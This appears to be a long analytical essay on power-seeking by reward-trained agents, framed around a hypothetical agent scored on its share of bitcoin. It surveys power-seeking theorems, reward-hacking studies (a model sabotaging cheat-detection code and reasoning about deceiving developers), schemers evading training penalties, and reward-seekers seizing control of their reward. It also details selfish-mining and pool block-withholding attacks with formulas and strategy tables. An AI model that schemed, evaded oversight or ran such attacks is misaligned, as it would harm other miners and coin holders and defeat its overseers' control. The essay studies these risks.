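Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the idea. They define the power that an agent has in a situation s by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

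power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. As before, γ sets how much later rewards count. The first factor converts a total into an average per step. Suppose each situation has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one situation forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two situations and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

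To see how the theorem works, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a building and stay forever in one of its three rooms. Each of the four endings has a different reward. If we assign those rewards to the endings in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest one in a quarter of the assignments and a room gets it in the rest. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore avoid shutdown under most assignments. Turner and colleagues prove this for much larger environments in which one choice leads to more possible endings than another.

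The researchers don't prove that such an agent would harm anyone. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but say they don't yet formally understand when or why this would happen.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about what an agent will do by shuffling its rewards, since it pursues the goal it actually has. He also suggests replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorem then implies that, under most versions of a goal, the agent would prefer to go to Dreamland and, for example, count sheep. If that seems absurd because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

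We don't need the shuffling for the coin agent, because we know its goal. Whether it has reason to avoid shutdown depends on how the company calculates the reward. If the agent receives no reward while it's off, it would lose every future day's score, but if the company kept crediting it for the coins in its wallet, it would lose only the further coins it would have gained.

Gallow makes a different objection, that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, he says, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. She might want only to fetch someone a quart of milk quickly, and gathering resources would delay that. He finds that random desires would bias Sia towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her desires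 unchanged and give her more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

His conclusion does not reassure us about an agent whose designer chose a resource as its goal, but his point about costs applies to every theft the agent might attempt.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original idea. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Money might come close to extending the range in every direction, because it helps with almost any goal.

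But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in many such cases nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. He thinks the theory predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Owning nearly all of a currency isn't the same as having that power, since everyone else could switch to another currency.

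Thorstad also points out that someone can want a thing without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that an AI system would want power so much more than everything else that it would disempower humanity to get it.

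This reply works much better for a language model told to collect coins than for a Q-learning program, which has no sense of fairness to restrain it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that a badly worded goal needn't lead to monstrous behaviour, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with a real wallet.

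Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. Gallow finds some bias towards doing so, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. If that argument is right, the coin agent might have less reason to stop the company from changing the agent's objective.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

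The 2019 theorem is about optimal policies, which real training procedures are unlikely to find in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) does not assume optimality. It finds similar tendencies in many decision-making procedures that are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing a setting can redirect them from one outcome to another.

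*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar, applies this work to goals that an agent learns. Many goals may be consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result, an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The result still assumes that the agent has a goal and pursues it competently, and it does not cover theft.

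Turner has since criticised his earlier approach. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. In another post there, he says that focusing on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about AI alignment.

Thorstad describes a simple experiment in which the learned goal differed from the intended one. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means of getting reward. Thorstad doubts that a model trained on a large part of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake. Coins, like the keys, are a means to an end, and an agent trained when it had very few coins might keep collecting them long after its designer would have preferred it to do something else.

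### The record of reward hacking

Specification gaming is much older than language models. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program, produced by simulated evolution, learned to make moves extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to store a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so they lost.

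Most of the well-known cases since then had no such victims, although the designers didn't get what they wanted. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course, and a robot that appeared to grasp an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. The tic-tac-toe program is closer to the coin agent because it improved its results by disabling competitors. It had no concept of a crash, but moves that happened to cause one won games, and evolution kept the programs that made them.

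In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. It has since become common in the most capable models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely try to score well in ways their users didn't intend. They write programs that give the right answers only on the known tests, train models on the data meant for testing them, and play down problems with their own work. Models have also cheated at chess when told to win. Current models seem especially likely to misbehave when a task is very ambitious or impossible, and owning as much of the world's bitcoin as possible is an ambitious task.

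In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of the side effects of a model learning to cheat. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real tasks where they knew these tricks would work. The model learned to use the tricks, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in about half of its answers.

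This matters for the coin agent because small frauds are easier to commit in training than large thefts. If an agent earned reward by billing customers twice, it might also become more willing to break into wallets, even if it had never had access to one. However, the researchers made cheating easy to find by describing it in advance and choosing vulnerable tasks. The effect largely disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

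### Wanting coins and wanting reward

An agent trained on its share of the coins could learn to pursue either the coins themselves or the reward it received for them. Agents with these two goals would behave differently only when they could gain one without the other.

| Situation | Agent that wants coins | Agent that wants reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It could change the reward directly | Gains nothing by doing so | Changes it and needs no more coins |
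| The company offers it the maximum reward for doing nothing | Goes on acquiring coins | Might accept |
| It could steal with a high risk of detection | Compares the coins with the risk of shutdown or seizure | Avoids the theft if a penalty is likely |
| Training ends and nobody calculates the reward | Goes on acquiring coins | Hard to predict |

For other coin holders, the most important difference between a coin-seeker and a reward-seeker is how much they lose when the agent is satisfied. A company can give a reward-seeker a perfect score by typing a 1 into a computer, which takes nothing from other people, but a coin-seeker has a perfect score only when nobody else has any coins.

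Redwood Research considers reward-seekers safer than AI systems with ambitious long-term goals partly for this reason. Each instance of a reward-seeker also cares mainly about its own current task, so it would readily report another instance's misconduct if this earned it a reward. And because it can't wait years for a better opportunity, it's likely to cheat early and clumsily enough for somebody to notice.

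A patient coin-seeker might be harder to spot. Cotra distinguishes "saints", which want what their designers really want, from "sycophants", which want only approval, and "schemers", which behave well as long as that serves their own plans. All three could do equally well in training. A coin-seeker that understood its situation could be a schemer, running an honest translation business until it had access to a large exchange.

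Punishing the thefts that overseers discover may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose they catch nine thefts out of ten. A theft that they catch costs the agent the equivalent of 10 coins in reward, and one that they miss brings in 100. The average theft is still worth

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 100 = +1

so training would, on average, strengthen stealing compared with doing nothing. A larger penalty would change the sign, but the agent might then learn to steal only when nobody could find out. Cotra says that people have very different intuitions about this. Some think that even one mistake in 10,000 would favour a deceptive model over an honest one. Others compare training to bringing up a child, who sometimes gets away with eating sweets in secret but still learns that it's wrong to go behind people's backs.

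Reward-seekers can become dangerous too. Redwood Research worries that someone else could control one by offering it reward. A thief, for example, might persuade the company's agent to hand over its keys. A reward-seeker might also acquire more ambitious goals while it works, particularly if its task is very ambitious. And a sufficiently capable one might decide that it could guarantee its reward only by taking control of the computer that calculates it and stopping anyone from taking the computer back. It would then have a reason to harm anyone who could turn that computer off, including people who had no money.

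## Bitcoin mining: a share objective whose best strategy is known

In the long run, a Bitcoin miner's income depends on its share of the blocks, so a miner can earn more by making other miners' blocks worthless. Researchers have calculated when this is profitable and the best strategy for doing it. Others have given learning programs the same problem and compared the programs' strategies with the best one.

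### How miners compete for new coins

To add a block, a miner's computers try one number after another until they find one that, when scrambled together with the block's contents, gives a result below a target. There is no shortcut, and every try has the same chance of success. A miner with a tenth of all the mining power therefore has a one in ten chance of finding the next block, however long it has already been searching.

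Each block refers to the one before it, forming a chain. When two miners find a block at almost the same moment, the chain forks into two branches. Under Bitcoin's rules, miners should work on the longest branch they know of or, if two are equally long, on the one they received first. Eventually one branch becomes longer and all miners switch to it. Miners who found blocks on the shorter branch earn nothing for them. Accidental forks are rare because a block spreads in seconds, while the network takes about ten minutes to find one. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, put the rate at about one fork every 60 blocks.

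After every 2,016 blocks on the main chain, the software compares the time they took with the intended two weeks and adjusts the puzzle's difficulty. If the blocks took three weeks, the puzzle becomes a third easier. New coins therefore appear at a roughly constant rate, whatever the miners do.

This rule counts only the blocks on the main chain. If an attacker gets other miners' blocks discarded, the chain grows too slowly, the rule makes the puzzle easier, and the missing coins go to whoever finds the later blocks, including the attacker. Another miner's loss can therefore raise the attacker's share both by shrinking the total and by giving the attacker more coins.

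### Selfish mining, step by step

A miner is called honest if it follows the rules and publishes each block as soon as it finds it. Eyal and Sirer's attacker keeps its blocks secret and builds a private branch on top of them. The other miners, who don't know about this branch, go on extending the public one. The attacker then publishes just enough of its blocks to make them abandon their work.

What it does depends on its lead, the number of blocks by which the private branch is longer than the public one.

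| Lead | If the attacker finds the next block | If another miner finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Keeps it secret; the lead is now 1 | Accepts it; the others earn 1 block |
| 1 | Keeps it secret; the lead is now 2 | Publishes its own block at once, making a tie |
| Tie | Publishes it and earns 2 blocks | Each side earns 1 block if the new one extends the attacker's branch; otherwise the others earn 2 |
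| 2 | Keeps it secret; the lead is now 3 | Publishes the whole branch, which is longer by one, and earns 2 blocks |
| 3 or more | Keeps it secret; the lead grows by 1 | Publishes one block, which it is sure to be paid for; the lead shrinks by 1 |

The attacker risks losing a block only when it is withholding exactly one. Once it is two ahead, every block the others find on the public branch is wasted.

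### The formula

Let α be the attacker's share of all mining power. Let γ be the share of honest miners who build on the attacker's block in a tie, which depends on how quickly that block reaches them. (Q-learning uses both letters too, with unrelated meanings.) Eyal and Sirer work out how often the attacker is in each row of the table, count the blocks that each side earns there, and divide the attacker's by the total. Its share of the main chain is

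R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] ÷ [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

for any α up to one half. An honest miner's share would simply be α.

| Share of mining power | Share of blocks, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| 45% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 70.9% |

The attack beats honest mining when α is above (1 − γ) ÷ (3 − 2γ). The threshold is a third for an attacker that loses every tie race (γ = 0), a quarter for one that wins half of them (γ = 0.5), and zero for one that always wins (γ = 1). Eyal and Sirer thought a determined attacker could get γ close to 1 cheaply, by adding many non-mining computers to the network to pass on its blocks ahead of everyone else's.

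Above the threshold, the attacker earns more per unit of mining power as its share of the total grows. With γ = 0, an attacker with 40% of the total earns 21% more per unit than it would by mining honestly, and one with 45% earns 45% more. Eyal and Sirer predicted that profit-seeking miners would therefore join the attacker until it had a majority. The attacker could then ignore everyone else's blocks and collect all the new coins.

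### A larger share of fewer coins

Take the miner with 40% of the power and γ = 0, and follow the next 100 blocks that anyone finds.

| | Found | Kept | Discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | 40 | 34.1 | 5.9 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 36.4 | 23.6 |
| Total | 100 | 70.5 | 29.5 |

The attacker keeps about 34 blocks, whereas honest mining would have earned it 40. It gives up about 6 blocks to make the other miners lose about 24, which game theorists call spite. Its income falls, but its share of the new coins rises immediately from 40% to 48.4% (34.1 of 70.5 blocks).

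The difficulty adjustment turns the larger share into a larger income. Because three blocks in ten are discarded, the first 2,016 blocks on the main chain take about 20 days. The attacker earns 975 of them, but honest mining would have earned it 1,144 in that time. The puzzle then gets easier and the chain returns to its normal speed. From then on, the attacker earns 975 blocks every two weeks, instead of the 806 it would earn by mining honestly. It recovers its losses after about 34 days, and then gains roughly 169 extra blocks, or 527 coins, every two weeks.

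*Incentive Attacks in BTC* (Doger and Ulukus, 2025) cites a proof that honest mining would be the best strategy without the difficulty adjustment. At a fixed difficulty, a miner finds the same number of blocks whether it publishes or withholds them, so withholding can only make it lose some.

How the miner's score is calculated therefore matters a lot in the first few weeks. An agent scored on its share of *newly issued* coins would score higher immediately. The company's agent, scored on its share of *all* coins, would score lower than if it had mined honestly. Each of the 5.9 blocks it loses lowers its score with weight 1 − s, where s is its share of all coins, and each of the 23.6 blocks the others lose raises its score with weight s. The gain outweighs the loss only if the agent already owns more than a fifth of all bitcoins.

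The delay could also stop a program from learning the attack. If it tried withholding blocks for a week and was rewarded each day for the coins it earned, training would weaken the behaviour, even though withholding would have become profitable a month later. Doger and Ulukus calculate that Eyal and Sirer's strategy becomes profitable in less than eight weeks for a wide range of α and γ, which casts doubt on many researchers' suggestion that the delay also explains why human miners don't attack.

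A miner can also exploit the difficulty adjustment without causing any blocks to be discarded. It leaves Bitcoin for two weeks to mine Bitcoin Cash, a smaller currency that uses the same equipment, and returns when Bitcoin's puzzle has become easier. In Doger and Ulukus's model, a miner with 10% of the power who keeps switching earns about 5% more than it would by staying. The miners who stay on Bitcoin gain just as much per unit of power. For a 10% miner with γ = 0.9, switching earns more than selfish mining, but for a 40% miner with γ = 0.4, selfish mining overtakes switching after about eight weeks.

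### Computing the best strategy

Eyal and Sirer wrote down one strategy and showed that it could beat honest mining. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, looked for the best one. They described the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, which is a list of the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probabilities of what happens next, and the reward. A situation consists of the lengths of the two branches and whether a tie is possible or already under way. The attacker has four actions:

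- *adopt*: give up the private branch and accept the public one
- *override*: publish enough blocks to be one ahead
- *match*: publish enough to tie
- *wait*: publish nothing and keep mining

Standard methods for such problems maximise a total or an average, but the attacker wants to maximise a ratio. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore guess the largest share the attacker can get, then adjust the guess. Suppose the guess is that a 40% miner can get 45% of the blocks. The computer then adds 0.55 to the score for each of the attacker's blocks that ends up on the chain and subtracts 0.45 for each of the other miners'. If the best strategy has a positive average score, the attacker can get more than 45%, and the next guess is higher. When the guess is right, the best strategy's average score is exactly zero. The two weights are again 1 − s and s, so the score rewards destroying other miners'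 blocks.

Under Eyal and Sirer's strategy, the attacker gives up its private branch as soon as the public branch is ahead, but the best strategy is to keep mining on it for longer. At γ = 0, an attacker with about a third of the mining power should keep going when it is behind by two blocks to one and give up only at three to one. If it has four blocks, it should keep going even when the others have six.

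This persistence raises a miner's share of the blocks only slightly, from 33.3% to 33.7% for a miner with exactly a third of the power and from 78.3% to 80.2% for one with 47.5%. No strategy can give a miner with a fraction α of the power more than α ÷ (1 − α) of the blocks, because each of the attacker's blocks can displace at most one block mined by others. For a miner with 40% of the power, that limit is two thirds.

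Sapirshtein and colleagues also show that if blocks take time to travel, the threshold disappears and honest mining is no longer the best strategy for any miner, however small. A miner can do better by following the rules until a long accidental fork leaves it just one block behind, and then trying to catch up instead of conceding. A small miner would gain almost nothing from this, because the proof needs the fork to be long enough and long accidental forks are extremely rare.

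### Learning the attack from reward

Computing the best strategy requires someone to specify all the probabilities in advance, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a simulator to experiment in. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024), a review of the field, reports that even Q-learning with a simple table can come close to the best strategy. The study it describes used Sapirshtein and colleagues' model, and a table becomes too slow to be practical when there are many more situations to store.

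*SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the table with a neural network. At each step of the simulation, the agent finds a block with probability α, and otherwise someone else does. The agent sees the lengths of the two branches and the state of any tie, then picks one of the same four actions. In one of the simpler settings, it settled on a strategy after about 100,000 steps.

With γ = 0.5, the agent learned to mine honestly when it had less than a quarter of the mining power, where withholding blocks would not have increased its share. Above a quarter, where withholding did increase its share, it learned this harmful strategy and came within 1% of the computed optimum.

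Hou and colleagues then let the agent's share of the mining power fluctuate, as it does when other miners come and go. They trained the agent on random fluctuations around 40% and tested it on five weeks of data from real currencies in 2019. The agent started each test with a 40% share.

| Currency | Honest mining | Eyal and Sirer's strategy | Computed optimum for constant power | Learned strategy |
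| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin | 39.8% | 54.0% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| Litecoin | 40.8% | 56.4% | 60.3% | 60.8% |

On the Bitcoin data, the learned strategy earned a share almost 50% larger than honest mining did. Its small advantage over the computed strategy could be due to chance.

Using the same method, the researchers also found an attack that was new to them. They built a simplified version of a voting system then planned for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. Voters put down a deposit and vote for a recent block, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint needs two thirds of the votes to win, and anyone who voted for a losing one forfeits part of their deposit. An earlier analysis had concluded that voting honestly was the best strategy when everyone else did so, but it had left out mining.

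The agent could do both. It secretly mined a branch containing two checkpoints and released the first when an honest checkpoint appeared. It waited until almost a third of the votes had gone to the honest checkpoint, because its own could not have reached two thirds if any more had. Then it released the second, which made its branch longer. The remaining voters followed their rules and voted for the agent's checkpoint, and those who had voted early were fined. This raised the agent's share of the voting rewards by up to 30%. The agent learned to get honest voters fined, without being programmed to, because the fines increased its share.

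Later work made the simulations more realistic, and mostly found that smaller miners could profit too. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes WeRLman, a 2022 system that combines a neural network with a search through possible futures. It accounts for occasional transactions with very large fees, which are worth competing for. WeRLman's estimate of Bitcoin's threshold was about 25%, falling to 20%, 17% and 12% after three, four and five halvings of the block reward. A 2023 extension added small miners who favour whichever branch leaves them more fees to collect. If half the miners behave like this, the threshold drops from 25% to 21%.

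A calculation that involves no learning supports the same conclusion. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, in *Selfish Mining Under General Stochastic Rewards*, find that combining fees with the block reward lowers the threshold by 22%. Fees can change suddenly. When a service named Babylon launched on Bitcoin in August 2024, they rose from 0.14 coins in one block to 9.5 in the next.

None of these learning systems can show that it has found the best attack, or that no attack exists. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that some researchers have therefore gone back to older reinforcement-learning methods, which allow more exact answers.

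### What the designers supplied

The agent in *SquirRL* discovered only part of its strategy. Its designers chose what it could see and gave it the four actions that Sapirshtein and colleagues had already proved sufficient for the best possible attack by a single miner. One of these actions, *wait*, let the agent hide a block, so it only had to learn when to do so.

The designers' choice of reward also removed the problem of the delay. Hou and colleagues note that real miners seem to care about coins per day, but mostly rewarded their agents for relative gains, reasoning that the two are nearly equivalent over several difficulty adjustments. An episode in the experiments with several attackers lasted only 100 blocks, far too short for the mining difficulty to change. The agents therefore never experienced the month of losses that a real attacker would face first.

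Those experiments were harder to learn from, and the designers gave the agents more help. For part of the training, they added a small reward for waiting. They also started episodes partway through attacks by the computed strategy, so that agents would see situations they might never have reached themselves. This help makes sense when testing a currency for weaknesses, but because of it, we can't tell from the results how often an unassisted program would find the attack.

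A language-model agent wouldn't need this help. Eyal and Sirer's paper has been public since 2013 and sets out the strategy in 27 lines of pseudocode, so a model that had read it could go straight to deciding whether to use the strategy.

### Several attackers at once

The thresholds so far assume one attacker among honest miners. They fall if several miners attack independently. *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of 21% each for two attackers, and cites thresholds from earlier simulations of 15% each for five attackers and 12% each for seven. *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* (Marmolejo-Cossío, Brigham and colleagues, 2019) examines a milder strategy in which a miner never hides more than two blocks. Eight miners with 11% each all earn more if they all use this strategy than if they are all honest.

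But a miner with 11% of the power would lose by attacking alone, so the first to attack would have to accept a loss. These figures also come from miners who stick to a fixed strategy. Hou and colleagues trained several agents against one another and let each keep adjusting its strategy. With three learning agents, none earned more than it would have by mining honestly, despite the bonus for waiting. In one run, where three agents each had 17.3% of the power, one began forcing more ties, immediately lost reward and went back to mining honestly. They say this suggests, but doesn't prove, that honest mining is stable among three or more strategic miners.

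The result depends on details of the simulator, so it warrants some caution. In an earlier version, an agent with 20% of the mining power earned less than an honest miner even if it copied the honest strategy, because the simulator forced it to move after the honest miner. The researchers had to change the timing.

*Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) notes that observers have seen little selfish mining on Bitcoin in more than sixteen years, though a project named Qubic campaigned openly against a smaller currency, Monero, in 2025. Competition between strategic miners could be one reason, and the initial losses another. Lack of size is a less convincing explanation, because the largest group of Bitcoin miners has 25–28% of the mining power, which is enough if it can win half of the ties. An attack would also be conspicuous, since miners in the 40% example would see 30 blocks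 in 100 discarded, although Eyal and Sirer point out that an attacker could hide its identity by publishing from many addresses.

### Cheating a mining pool

A small miner might wait years to find a block, so most join pools, which share out the income. To measure each member's work, the pool asks for *partial solutions*, results that come close to the target but usually miss it. A member can cheat by submitting its partial solutions but throwing away any that would make a real block. Under this scheme, known as *block withholding*, the member still gets paid, but the pool earns nothing from its work. In 2014, a pool named Eligius announced that it had lost 300 bitcoins this way.

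Throwing away a winning ticket looks like pure sabotage, but it can pay. Suppose the attacker and the honest members of a pool each have 20% of all mining power. The attacker puts a tenth of its power into the pool, withholds the blocks it finds there, and mines honestly with the rest. The pool pays its members in proportion to their partial solutions whenever it finds a block. Using the formulas in Doger and Ulukus (2026), in *All-out Attack*, the new coins end up as follows:

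| | Before | During the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | 20% | 20.2% |
| Honest pool members | 20% | 18.6% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 61.2% |

Infiltration has the same weakness as destroying a rival's coins, because the bystanders gain about 2% and the attacker only about 1%. If two pools infiltrate each other, both can end up worse off than if neither had. The agents in *SquirRL* still learned to do it. Hou and colleagues had two learning pools each choose how much mining power to send into the other, and after a million rounds both were within 0.01 of the levels that game theory predicts.

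Most large pools now pay a fixed amount for each partial solution, whether or not the pool finds a block. Earlier studies had concluded that withholding blocks couldn't profit an attacker under this system. Doger and Ulukus show that this is true only while the difficulty stays the same. The best attack is to put all one's computing power into the pool and never hand in a block. The attacker loses almost nothing at first, because the pool still pays for its partial solutions. Once the difficulty falls, the same computers earn more, and the attacker's income rises from α to α ÷ (1 − α).

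An attacker with 20% of the power would earn 25% more, but so would every other miner, per unit of power. The pool's operator pays for all of it, at a cost of about 1,575 coins every two weeks. An agent scored on its share of all miners' income would gain nothing from this attack, since everyone's income rises by the same proportion. An agent scored on its share of all coins would gain, because the operator's coins count in the total too. (An operator would surely notice a theft on this scale, since its pool would find far fewer blocks than its members' partial solutions implied.)

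Withholding blocks from a pool can also avoid the long wait for a profit. Doger and Ulukus (2025) examine an attacker that changes how much of its mining power it puts into the pool after finding a block there, and publishes the hidden block if an outsider finds a rival one. For many combinations of α and γ, especially against small pools, this attacker profits before the difficulty changes. A program that learned only from quick rewards could therefore learn this strategy more easily than selfish mining.

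### Changing the rules of mining

Eyal and Sirer suggested a small fix: a miner that sees two branches of equal length should choose between them at random instead of taking the one that arrived first. In a tie, an attacker with fast connections then gets only half the honest miners to work on its branch, so γ is 0.5 and the threshold for their strategy rises from nearly zero to a quarter.

Sapirshtein and colleagues found that the best strategy is still profitable under this rule for an attacker with more than 23.2% of the mining power. When miners choose randomly between tied branches, an attacker that has fallen behind can catch up late and still attract half the miners. Under the old rule, they would have stayed with the branch they saw first. The change also helps attackers with slow connections, who would otherwise lose nearly every tie.

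Other proposals make larger changes. *Freshness Preferred* puts timestamps on blocks so that miners can favour recent ones. Its inventor said this would raise the threshold to 32%, but a trusted party has to issue the timestamps. *Publish or Perish* ignores blocks that arrive too late. *Nik Defense* (Nikhalat-Jahromi, Saghiri and Meybodi, 2023) uses a simple learning program on each miner's computer to adjust how it resolves forks, and reports thresholds of up to 40% in simulations. Strongchain pays miners for near misses and counts them towards the strength of a branch, so a hidden branch has to outweigh all the work that went into the public one. Perešíni and colleagues cite thresholds of 40–43% for Strongchain, but they also report that an attacker with γ = 0 earns more under Fruitchain, a protocol designed to resist selfish mining, than under Bitcoin.

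The difficulty rule could also count discarded blocks. The puzzle would then no longer get easier when an attacker wasted other miners' work, so the miner with 40% of the mining power would earn 34 blocks instead of 40 for as long as it attacked. Honest mining has been proved to bring in the most coins under this rule. Doger and Ulukus object that the other miners would lose much more than the attacker, 39% of their income against 15%. Those who could no longer cover their electricity bills would leave, and the attacker's share of the mining power would grow. A miner scored on its share of the new coins would benefit even before they left, because it would already be getting 48.4%.

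## Agents trained by reward in games over scarce resources

The mining programs started with a short list of actions chosen to suit the attack. A more basic experiment is to put untrained agents in a simple world with limited food, give them a weapon and see whether they learn to use it.

### Two agents and a patch of apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents by reward in a game named Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each sees the part of the grid around it as coloured pixels and can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed time. An agent hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a fixed time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit.

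The agents used Q-learning, with a neural network instead of a table to estimate the value of each action. They started by acting at random and trained for 40 million steps. DeepMind (2017), the AI company where the researchers worked, explained that game theorists usually treat cooperation as a single yes-or-no choice, but these agents had to learn the sequence of moves needed for each option.

The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away. They measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training. When further training changed how often an agent fired, the rate almost always rose.

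### Why counting apples was enough

The reward in Gathering is the number of apples an agent collects, not its share of them. Aggression still increases an agent's reward because the patch produces a limited number of apples, and an agent that is alone gets all of them. Suppose one apple grows every 5 steps, the two agents split the apples equally, and chasing and hitting the rival takes 10 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing.

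| Situation | Apples lost while attacking | Extra apples while the rival is away | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce apples, rival away for 25 steps | 1 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Scarce apples, rival away for 5 steps | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| More apples than both can collect, rival away for 25 steps | 2 | 0 | −2 |

In the last row, where each agent can collect an apple every 5 steps, a share objective would change the result. Over 1,000 steps, two peaceful agents would collect 200 apples each. If one of them attacked once, it would finish with 198 and its rival with 195, so its share would rise from 50% to 50.4%. An agent scored on its share would have a reason to attack even when apples were plentiful.

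For the company's agent, the nearest equivalent to the apples is income from new blocks or translation customers that somebody else would otherwise earn. Coins that people already own are different, because removing an owner for 25 steps wouldn't free the coins for the agent to take.

Leibo and colleagues also matched peaceful agents, trained where apples were plentiful, against aggressive ones, trained where apples were scarce. Most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. One motive for attacking is greed, because an agent can take all the apples once its rival is gone. The other is fear, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents each get some by repeatedly removing each other. A high rate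 of fire can therefore result from the other agent's behaviour as much as from an agent's own greed.

Agents that gave more weight to later rewards were more aggressive, since an attack takes time now but yields more apples later. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Hitting a moving target takes more capacity to learn than walking to an apple. In a second game, where two wolves got more reward by hunting together, larger networks made agents more cooperative because cooperation was the harder strategy to learn there. Greater capability made agents better at whatever was rewarded, which for the coin agent might be honest translation or theft, depending on which is harder to learn.

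Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience were less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helps agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it.

### An orchard that can die

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the apples can run out, unlike those in Gathering, which always grow back. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing a new apple if more than four other apples are nearby, a 1% chance if only one or two are, and no chance if there are none. Twelve agents share the orchard, and a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps.

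For the first 900 episodes or so, the agents were clumsy and the orchard stayed healthy. They found no benefit in firing and quickly stopped. Then they became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

From around episode 1,500, the agents discovered that when apples were very scarce, hitting a rival with the beam kept it from taking the remaining apples. They then began to fire when apples were more plentiful too. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because some agents were always out of the game and the orchard had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents exhausted the orchard much more often.

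The agents would have seemed peaceful in a test after 900 episodes. They later became skilled enough to make apples scarce, which made firing worthwhile even though the reward and the weapon had stayed the same. A similar test of a coin agent might also miss an incentive that appears only once many capable agents compete for the same customers.

Removing people from an orchard lets apples grow, so the harvest recovers. The supply of a capped currency doesn't grow in this way, because removing its owners creates no coins.

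In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it without exhausting it, while the others stripped most of the remaining map. It collected more apples than they did. When all twelve could fire, on maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. On one such map with an especially rich region, the others never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, being the first to learn brought no lasting advantage.

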